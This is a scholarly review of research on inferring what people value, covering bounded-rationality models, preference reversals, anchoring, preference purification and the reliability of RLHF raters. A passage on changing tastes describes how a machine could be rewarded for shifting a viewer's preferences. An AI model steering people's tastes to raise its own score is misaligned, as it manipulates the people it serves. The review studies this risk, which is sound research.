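Freedman and colleagues prove that some errors in a human model balance out. If a person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and both sets are equally likely to be the real one, mistaking one for the other helps as much as it hurts on average.

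They suggest that designers should assume a large set of options, which makes the disasters less likely. This would not help in the peanut example, where the machine's set is already too large. It also did not help in their one test with a realistic bias, where the loss was 0.67. In that test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the machine's set also included others. The other tests were less realistic because they used randomly chosen sets, and people do not overlook options at random.

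### Limited planning

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who cannot plan all the way to their goal. The simulated person searches for a plan until the search reaches a randomly chosen limit, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. Mistakes come from stopping the search too early, so they tend to follow a pattern.

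In one of their tasks, a player has to reach one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. One player uses a key to get closer to the blue gem, without realising that reaching it takes two more keys. The player fails, but the attempt makes sense only for someone who wants the blue gem. Another player sets off without a necessary key and has to turn back. Even after this player turned back, a machine using the Boltzmann model continued to rate the wrong gem as the most likely goal, because the model treats undoing a move as a fairly likely random error.

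Eight people watched ten such attempts, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the player wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-planning model's inferences and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann model's. As with the doughnut shop, these correlations measure the models' agreement with onlookers.

The limited-planning model was faster than ordinary Boltzmann inference, but the results on accuracy are more mixed. Ordinary Boltzmann inference was too slow for most of the tasks, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version that had access to the players' routes in advance. After a quarter of the moves, the limited-planning model picked the right goal more often than this version in three of four tasks, but after three quarters it was right less often in all four.

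Five people also played two of the tasks, 30 times each. Given three quarters of the moves, the limited-planning model identified the right goal in 79% of attempts with three possible goals and 73% with five. Both rates are well above chance, and the model had not been fitted to these people. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report no result for the Boltzmann model on the same attempts, so the study does not show that a better account of planning improves inference about real people. They also acknowledge that people's real goals are not limited to a short list.

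### Memory

People also act on what they remember. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated someone who looks at an object in one room, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards a matching object at the end. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. The simulated person knows this and plans around it. With perfect memory, the person looks once and leaves. With a 40% chance of forgetting, the person looks longer before leaving. At 70%, the person sometimes turns back to check, and at 100%, the person guesses without looking.

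Turning back would seem irrational to an observer who assumed perfect memory. The machine instead estimated how forgetful the person was, choosing from eleven possible rates of forgetting. After 100 steps, its estimate was off by less than 0.01 on average. A second machine used these estimates to decide how to help. It mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told very forgetful people which way to go.

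Zhu and colleagues gave the machine the reward function and the exact form of forgetting, so it inferred only a limitation, not values. The experiment shows that a mental limit can be easy to measure when the goal is known. Ghosal and colleagues also relied on this when they estimated β. If the goal were unknown too, a guess at the end of the corridor could mean that the person had no memory or that they didn't care which way they turned.

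### People who are still learning

All of these methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the machine observes them. But someone with a new film subscription may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what a machine can infer from such a person, though they ran no experiments.

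First, they assume only that the person learns well enough for the average loss from bad choices to shrink towards zero. The machine can then find the person's preferred action by predicting that they will repeat their last action, but it cannot learn how good the other actions are. For example, someone who chooses thrillers every night from the start may love thrillers or like all genres equally, and both explanations fit the assumption.

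The machine can learn much more if the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula and their estimates of the rewards gradually become correct. It then finds the rewards that would make the person choose each option as often as they have so far. If the person learns quickly enough, the average error roughly halves each time the number of observations quadruples.

Suppose a new customer prefers delivery option A by 1.39, on a form with nothing preselected. The customer picks an option at random for the first 50 orders and then chooses A 80% of the time. After 100 orders the customer has chosen A about 65% of the time, and a machine with β = 1 infers an advantage of 0.62. After 1,000 orders the share is 78.5% and the inferred advantage is 1.30.

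The method needs the right value of β and a person who tries every option at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann formula does not capture people's bounded rationality. The method also corrects only for mistakes that people stop making, and some shoppers may never learn to check a preselected form.

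## Preferences that are formed or changed while people choose

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers already had a taste to discover. This is always true of simulated people, because a researcher wrote the taste into the program, but it may not be true of real people. Since the 1970s psychologists have collected cases in which people's preferences depend on how they are asked about them, and some have concluded that people often form a preference while answering. If someone had no preference beforehand, no model of human choice, however good, can recover one.

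### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected values were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

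A person who has one value for each bet should put the higher price on the bet they chose. Across six pairs of bets, the students often put the higher price on the bet they had not chosen.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the long shot 49% of the time but gave it the higher price 88% of the time. Suppose a machine assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and treats pricing a bet higher as choosing it. It would infer from the choices that the two bets are almost equally good, with the safer one better by 0.04, and from the prices that the long shot is better by 2.03.

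Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random errors could explain the table. Suppose each student has one true preference in each pair, which favours the safer bet with probability p, and misreports it at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares in the top row and q₃ and q₄ those in the bottom row, then

$$p(1-p) = \frac{q_1 q_4 - q_2 q_3}{(q_1 + q_4) - (q_2 + q_3)}$$

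The left side cannot exceed 0.25, whatever p is. The right side was 0.295 in this experiment and 0.315 and 0.270 in two others, so random error was not the only cause. The students weren't indifferent either. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how strongly they preferred the safer bet at 3.1 on average, whether or not they later priced the long shot higher.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people process bets differently when they price one than when they choose between two. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a 33% chance of $16 needs a lot, and people stop too soon and price it too high. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant said his assessment of a bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

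In the third experiment, 14 men played for real money and gave every answer three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven of them still showed the reversal at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of their interview with a student who chose a 35 in 36 chance of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 all three times. He finally priced the bet he preferred at 400 points and the other at 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550, trade it for the safer one, and buy that back for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

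The researchers interviewed the eleven men and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after hearing how such a cycle would drain their points. Two refused, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). Economists were sceptical. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reports that David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott designed a study to address all thirteen, and the reversals persisted.

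### Whether choices are more trustworthy than prices

People may have settled preferences that they reveal when they choose and distort when they set prices. Slovic describes a 1990 experiment he ran with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that gives this idea some support. They added a third option, a sum of money between a participant's prices for the two bets. For the student in the transcript, this might be 475 points. If he would rather have 475 points than play the long shot, he overpriced it when he asked for 550. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals, and only 10% came from circular choices. On this evidence, a machine could learn from choices and correct the prices.

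Choosing also affects which option people favour. In another problem Slovic describes, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. People who choose tend to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute, because that choice is easy to justify, while people who fill in a number have to weigh lives saved against cost. Both are reasonable ways to think about road safety, so neither response is obviously a mistake.

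Reward inference treats values as something that exists before anyone measures it and that people report with some error. Slovic thinks the evidence instead suggests that people construct many preferences on the spot, using strategies that depend on the task. He applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery.

If he is right, a human model can still be predictively accurate about the bets by forecasting the choice and the price separately. It can also be structurally accurate by describing how people start from the prize and adjust. The problem is normative accuracy. The formal proofs showed that behaviour does not determine which reward function is correct, but here there may be no correct one, at least for the question of which bet the student prefers.

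### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

When people contradict themselves, an AI can at least detect the inconsistency. But Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found preferences that look orderly and still depend on an arbitrary factor.

Researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The answers could lead to a real purchase, so honesty was in the students' interest. On average, the fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered $16 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the highest numbers offered $56. Offers for the other five products followed the same pattern.

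More than 95% of the students nevertheless valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this with the example of a student whose number ends in 25 and who would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. Her tastes don't settle whether she would pay $25, but she has to answer. If she says yes, she treats that answer as a precedent, so she must value the better wine at more than $25, and her later answers will be consistent with each other.

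Products have market prices that students might half remember, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise. In one, 132 people heard 30 seconds of it through headphones. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone stated the payment they would need to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, in much the same proportions.

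The order of the questions had a similar effect in an experiment with noises ten times as long and payments ten times as large. People who began with the shortest noise asked for $5.56 to hear 300 seconds of noise, while people who began with the longest asked for $3.65. Each group started with a largely arbitrary price and then adjusted it sensibly as the length changed.

The first price people were given also influenced them more than later ones. In one experiment, 44 people heard three different noises, each with its own suggested price. Those given 10 cents first and 90 cents last asked for 45 cents to hear the third noise again, while those given the same prices in the opposite order asked for 63 cents.

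Suppose a machine observes one of these people stating prices for an hour. The prices rise smoothly with the length of the noise and never conflict, so a simple reward function passes the usual tests by fitting them and predicting the next one well. But if the number at the start had been different, the machine would have inferred a different reward function with equal confidence. Consistency over time is therefore weak evidence that a person had the preference all along, because people also become consistent by remembering what they said. Ariely and colleagues go further in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) and challenge the assumption that people know their own tastes.

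### What stays stable, and what practice changes

The anchoring experiments also contain evidence of settled preferences. After pricing the long noises, 90 participants ranked 300 seconds of noise among ten other annoyances. On average it came second, just behind missing a bus by a few seconds and just ahead of buying spoiled milk. A person's social security number had changed their price by dollars but had no detectable effect on this ranking. People seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was compared with other annoyances, but not how much money that was worth.

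In these cases, a machine could accurately learn how someone ranks the options, but it shouldn't rely on its estimates of how much money each option is worth to them. This limits its usefulness for decisions that involve trade-offs. If a better keyboard costs $35 more than a basic one, knowing that someone prefers the better one isn't enough to decide whether to buy it.

Preference reversals are less common when prizes are harder to compare with a price. Slovic reports that they fell from 41% with money to 24% with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two. After many failed attempts, two teams of economists eliminated reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

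The anchoring results look less secure than they did in 2003. When other economists asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, that price did not change how much people valued the wine, even in a large sample. Random numbers evidently influence valuations in some circumstances and not in others, and a threefold difference in what people will pay for a keyboard is probably close to the largest effect they have.

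Becoming consistent with practice doesn't necessarily reveal a preference that was there from the start. The student who loses 150 points in each cycle can stop the losses by lowering his price for the long shot or by choosing it over the safer bet. Both changes make him consistent, but they imply opposite preferences. Practice would be good evidence of an existing preference if people ended up with the same preference wherever they started. Ariely and colleagues ran something close to this test when they auctioned the chance to earn money by listening to the noise. Within each group of six to eight bidders, the bids drew closer together over nine rounds. But groups that had started with a suggested price of 10 cents bid 67 cents on average for the longest noise, groups that had started with $1 bid $2.11, and the gap did not close.

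### Ranking only what choices never contradict

Economists have a practical reason to care about all this, since they judge policies by whether people get what they prefer. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to keep relying on choices but to draw conclusions only where the choices agree. They describe each decision by the set of options X and a frame f, meaning any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that nobody thinks should affect the person's welfare, such as a preselected box or a random number. If C(X, f) is what the person is willing to choose, then option x ranks above option y when

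$$y \notin C(X, f) \quad \text{for every } (X, f) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available}$$

In words, the person never chooses y when they could have had x.

Suppose a shopper orders A when the form preselects A, and B when it preselects B or nothing. The shopper sometimes chooses each option when the other is available, so the rule doesn't rank A against B. If the forms also offer a slow, expensive option C, which the website never preselects and the shopper never orders, the rule ranks both A and B above C. But if the website preselected C even once and the shopper accepted it, the rule would no longer rank A and B above C.

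The rule never overrules a choice, because it counts anything the person picks from a set, in any frame, as one of the best options in that set. No other rule with this property draws finer distinctions. Its rankings also never form a cycle. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z and z above x. When choosing from all three, the person would have to pick one while an option ranked above it was available, which the definition forbids. A machine that follows the rule therefore avoids the kind of cycle that could drain the student's points.

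Bernheim and Rangel apply their rule to coherent arbitrariness. Suppose one person would pay up to $16 for the keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. Under the rule, buying it for $10 is better than not buying it, and buying it for $60 is worse. Between $16 and $56, the rule doesn't rank either option above the other. If anchors have only a small effect, this range is narrow, and the rule comes close to standard economics.

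The literal rule is too strict for value learning. Under Boltzmann rationality, every option has some chance of being chosen, so over enough decisions no option would rank above any other. A machine would need a way to disregard rare choices, which means deciding what counts as a slip.

Bernheim and Rangel do allow some decisions to be left out. If we discard every form with a preselected option, only the blank form remains, and B ranks above A. But the reason for discarding the other forms can't come from the choices themselves. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who picks y over x a day in advance and x over y when the moment arrives. Some people will say the early choice is free of temptation, and others that only the later one reflects what the reward is really like. Bernheim and Rangel keep both choices and accept the ambiguity.

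Their approach defines welfare by choices rather than by a hidden reward function that explains them. A machine would be accurate if it reported a ranking where the choices support one and no ranking elsewhere. The normative assumption now concerns how to separate options from frames, because somebody must decide that a preselected box is part of the frame and the cost of delivery is part of the option.

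### Inferring the preference behind the bias

Other economists model the bias to get an answer even when choices conflict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) surveys these methods and then criticises them. One method, which Wakker designed with Han Bleichrodt and Jose Luis Pinto-Prades in 2001, is meant to recover "true tastes" in cases such as a physician treating an unconscious patient who had earlier answered a survey about health risks.

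Suppose the patient had said that living with the illness was as good as a treatment with a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death. If a cure is worth 1 and death 0, the answer taken at face value means that life with the illness is worth 0.90. But the students in Zurich gave a 90% chance a weight of 0.73. If the patient did the same, life with the illness is worth only 0.73. An operation with an 80% chance of a cure is a bad idea if life with the illness is worth 0.90, but a good one if it is worth 0.73.

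This is reward inference with a human model that includes biases. Infante and colleagues describe other methods with the same structure. In one model, shoppers give too much weight to whichever attribute of a product stands out, such as an unusually low price. An economist who observes enough of a shopper's choices can infer the undistorted weights, provided those weights exist.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

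Infante and colleagues call all this "preference purification" and argue that it rests on an implausible picture of people, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists have studied the shell in detail, but Infante and colleagues object that nobody has explained how the inner agent would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

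One example comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug, and could sell it, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Loss aversion would explain the gap. If losing a mug weighs 2.28 times as much as gaining one, which is close to the textbook figure, a mug worth $3.12 will have a selling price of $7.12. An economist who treats loss aversion as a bias will conclude that $3.12 is the true value. But a model in which people fail to appreciate a mug until they own it, and undervalue it by the same factor before then, fits both numbers equally well and makes $7.12 the true value. Both models give a definite answer, so an economist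 using either one could overlook the possibility that these students had no particular value in mind.

Advocates of purification often define a person's true preference as what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. They ask whether the cake's position would also affect SuperReasoner's choice. If seeing the cake simply makes Joe want it more, he has made no reasoning error for SuperReasoner to avoid, so the cake's position might affect SuperReasoner too.

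They make an exception for mistakes about objective matters. In some energy markets, suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. This can fairly be called a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same energy. By this standard, a machine could safely untick A if A and B were identical deliveries and A cost more, but not if A were faster and B cheaper.

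The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work is one of their main targets, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). He separates and questions three complaints: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose rather than satisfy such preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack. He had argued that satisfying a preference is not the same as being well off, and that preferences matter as evidence of what is good for a person. Defenders of purification also commonly deny that they need an inner rational agent.

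That denial is reasonable for modest corrections. A friend can tell a shopper that she has overlooked a cheaper tariff without assuming that she has a complete and consistent set of preferences. The denial is less convincing for a machine that outputs a full reward function, with a number for every outcome, because such a function describes someone with complete and consistent preferences. Some people may still have settled preferences, but the objection puts the burden on designers to show that different ways of asking lead to the same answer for the decisions their machine will handle.

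### Tastes that change, and machines that change them

People acquire tastes, lose them and sometimes change them on purpose, so even a settled preference may not last. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when an AI system's actions contribute to these changes. In their formal model, the person's current reward function is part of the state, so it can change from one step to the next.

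In a made-up example of the difficulty, a viewer gets 5 points of enjoyment from an evening of documentaries and 2 from an evening of quiz shows. After two evenings of quiz shows, the viewer's tastes change, and documentaries are then worth 1 point and quiz shows 8. A machine is given all of this information and picks the programmes for ten evenings.

| Tastes that count | Ten evenings of documentaries | Ten evenings of quiz shows |
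|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 50 | 20 |
| Those at the time of each programme | 50 | 68 |
| Those at the end | 50 | 80 |

Two of the three scores reward the machine for changing the viewer's tastes. Counting only the original tastes prevents that, but it would also stop a machine from helping someone through the dull early weeks of a language course they would come to love. A rule in the spirit of Bernheim and Rangel that acts only when the earlier and later tastes agree would give no guidance here.

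Carroll and colleagues show that techniques that assume preferences are fixed can implicitly reward an AI system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They compare eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences change. Each definition either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful, and they suspect there is no simple solution.

The machine in this example has a perfect human model, which predicts the viewer's enjoyment every evening and includes the cause of the change. Under two of the three scores, this accuracy makes the outcome worse, because a machine that didn't predict the change would have no reason to cause it. The machine still lacks a judgement about which of the viewer's tastes should count and which ways of changing them are acceptable.

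If people construct preferences in response to questions, then a machine that asks what someone wants helps to form the answer, even if no one intends it to. Slovic quotes colleagues who faced this problem in surveys about the environment and advised survey designers to act "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering one. People who rate AI answers may be constructing their preferences in the same way.

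### Clicks and stated wishes

Online platforms learn from large records of people's choices, yet many people say they regret the time they spend on these platforms. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only their behavior. These users make decisions in two ways: impulsively, continuing while the next item is tempting, and reflectively, considering whether their time is well spent.

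Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first video of a session is worth 3 to a person's reflective side and each later one subtracts 0.3 for lost time. After each video, impulse takes over with some probability and the person watches another; otherwise the person stops. If that probability is 50%, the average session has two videos and is worth 2.7. If the platform makes its videos more tempting and the probability rises to 90%, the average session has ten videos and is worth 0.3. At 95%, it would have twenty videos and be worth -2.7, so a person who anticipates this will delete the app. Until then, every change would have looked like an improvement to the platform because sessions got longer.

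People may also stay longer because the later videos are worth watching, and be happier for it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether engagement and happiness rise together depends on what kind of content the platform adds, so the platform can't tell from session length alone whether people are happier.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for such a conflict on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked about 800 users to judge posts that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them, largely by predicted engagement, and posts from a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to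 those in the chronological feed.

One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues simulated this, the posts in the feed were less angry and hostile. The feed also tended to favour posts from the user's own political side, because users gave low ratings to posts from the other side. What people say they want can still be biased, and asking them is another method of eliciting preferences, like asking for prices in the betting experiments.

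A model of clicks and a model of ratings can therefore each predict its target accurately and still lead to different feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which gives people an impulsive side and a reflective side, is probably closer to how people behave than either. It yields a single measure of welfare only because they count the reflective side's values and leave out the pleasure of following an impulse. Most people would make the same assumption about an evening they regret. The assumption is less obviously right for someone who plans to read serious news, watches comedy instead and goes to bed content.

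### Standards in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues, more radically, that preferences are a poor representation of what people value. A number shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why, for example because it is kinder, fairer or more beautiful. People also cannot always trade their values off against each other, so they may have no complete ranking, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires one.

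They propose that designers align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. People already hold professionals to such standards. A good accountant or doctor follows norms about honesty, competence and whose decision it is, and learns enough about the client's wishes to do the job, rather than trying to maximise the client's reward function.

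For the shopper, such a standard might require the machine to point out that the website has ticked A, describe both options fairly and let the shopper decide. The machine could do this without knowing which option the shopper prefers, or whether they had any preference before reading the form. It would then need an accurate understanding of the norms of its role and of what would inform or mislead the shopper.

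This proposal makes accurate reward inference much less important, but it still requires models of human behavior. To describe two options fairly, a machine has to account for people's tendency to anchor on the first price they see and keep whatever is already ticked. The negotiation would also be difficult, since people disagree about how much an assistant should interfere, and their opinions may depend on how they are asked. And if the standard returns every choice to the shopper, the shopper still has to read the form, which the machine was partly meant to prevent.

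## Experiments on the people who rate AI answers

The usual formula in RLHF treats each rater's answer as a stable preference plus random noise. In the ICML paper *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) break this into three assumptions: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many raters recovers the right answer when they disagree. They argue that researchers have worked hard on the third assumption but have hardly examined the first two.

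Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot, as in the betting and pricing experiments. A non-attitude is an answer from a rater who has no view but has to choose an answer. A measurement artifact comes from a rater who misread the task or didn't read the text. The idea of non-attitudes goes back to a 1964 study by Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question a few months apart.

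A single response doesn't show which type it is. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking again with one thing changed, such as the date, the wording, the order of the options, or the example used to test the same value. These checks still don't reveal when raters interpret the question differently. One rater may think "helpful" means informative and another may think it means comforting, yet both can be perfectly consistent.

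### The same question twice

The most direct retest comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like AI answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

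This sounds bad for RLHF, but stable preferences with ordinary noise would produce the same result. The shopper who picks delivery option A in 80% of orders has a fixed preference, and the chance that two of those orders match is

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A retest therefore measures how noisy people's judgements are, and only a result close to 50% would suggest that they have no preference. The result for the "slightly better" group is close to 50%, but that group contains only 29 comparisons. The researchers used only the "much better" judgements to train and test their model.

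Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale, for cases where one person had happened to rate two nearly identical items. They found 683, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by 15 points or more. That figure overstates how inconsistent the raters were, because only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer to the same prompt. In the other 71 the texts differed, so the raters may have liked one answer better. An appendix reports a rate of about 55% in a much larger pool of pairs. That rate hardly changes whether the prompts are identical or only loosely similar, which suggests that it mostly doesn't measure inconsistency either.

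They then classified the 44 strictest cases, in which the prompt, answer and AI model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts, and 1 a real but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. A reader could fairly call that answer either balanced or evasive.

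These proportions can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because every case was chosen for its inconsistency. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a view about the text. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they labelled all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. But the rater may have thought the greeting was fine each time and not known what number to give it, much as the people in Ariely and colleagues' study struggled to put a price on unpleasant noises. If so, the problem is the 100-point scale, and asking the rater to compare two greetings might have worked better.

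### The same request in different words

Rewording a question is a stronger test than repeating it, because it can reveal errors that all go in the same direction. In PluriHarms, another public dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent.

| What both prompts ask for | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
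|---|---|---|---|
| The education of executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

About the same share of raters made large jumps on the app and the reactor. The jumps on the app went in both directions and the averages came out almost equal, as the standard noise model predicts. But the average for the reactor moved by 15 points, and adding more raters would not remove that shift.

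A designer could add the effect of wording to the human model, but would then need to know which wording brings out the raters' real opinion. The data don't show whether 79.6 is too high or 64.7 too low. The raters may also have seen a difference the researchers missed. The first reactor prompt describes rapidly increasing reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the second describes maximising power while suppressing automatic shutdowns. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and there were only three pairs.

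Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey to see whether wording mattered outside these datasets, but it adds very little evidence. Its 15 participants rated two reworded pairs, and the average rating moved by 17.7 points, although only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. Only about two people changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift.

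### Dropping the least consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out unreliable raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. In their detailed results, however, the 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points.

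The more consistent raters were stricter, with a correlation of -0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, and that counting every rater equally makes the result too permissive.

That conclusion depends on how they measured inconsistency. They compared the spread of each rater's scores for all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread of the same number of scores drawn at random from that rater. They didn't ask anyone the same question twice. Suppose five privacy prompts range from a harmless question about school records to a request for help with stalking. A rater who gives all five a 90 counts as highly consistent, while one who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 counts as less consistent, even if she would give the same scores next week.

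Filtering by this measure could therefore remove people who judge case by case and keep those who disapprove of a whole topic, which would change whose values the machine learns rather than remove noise. In a simulation that drew five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. We should expect some of these changes from using any narrower group. Age, politics, religion and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so there is no simple way to screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

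### Choices swapped in secret

Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. In the original psychology experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

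Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of raters' choices. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%). One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

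The experiment doesn't establish Wu's conclusion that raters construct their preferences and that RLHF is learning from a signal nobody can check. A person can prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and forget which one a moment later, particularly when the page shows only one of them and says they chose it. Some people will also notice the swap and say nothing. In Wu's data, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who never objected described the trick afterwards.

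Participants' written reasons also often reflected their original choice, even when they didn't protest. About 35% of the reasons matched the answer that the participant had originally chosen, while 21% matched the substitute. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models sorted the reasons, with some manual checking, so the exact shares are uncertain.

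The 91% is also not an error rate for RLHF, because a real system records the rater's first click and nobody swaps it afterwards. Wu argues that raters who notice a swap but don't object would still corrupt the training data, but this is true only if something in the system has already reversed their choices. The result does matter for designers who ask raters to explain their choices and treat the explanations as evidence of what the raters value. Testing whether raters had the preference in the first place would require showing them the same pairs again, which Wu lists as future work.

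Wu also found that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when coin tosses would give 50%. Either many of these pairs are close calls, or different people want different things from an answer.

### How much bad labels matter

Wu then measured how much wrong labels harm reward models. He trained models on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of its 160,800 comparisons, and tested them on unaltered comparisons. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller of his two models picked the preferred answer only 4.5 percentage points less often than with none reversed. But the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, fell much faster. It halved when he reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

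Much of this follows from the Boltzmann formula. If people pick A over B 80% of the time, reversing 22% of the records at random lowers that to 67%, and A's inferred advantage drops from 1.39 to 0.69. A still ranks above B because random reversals act like a lower β.

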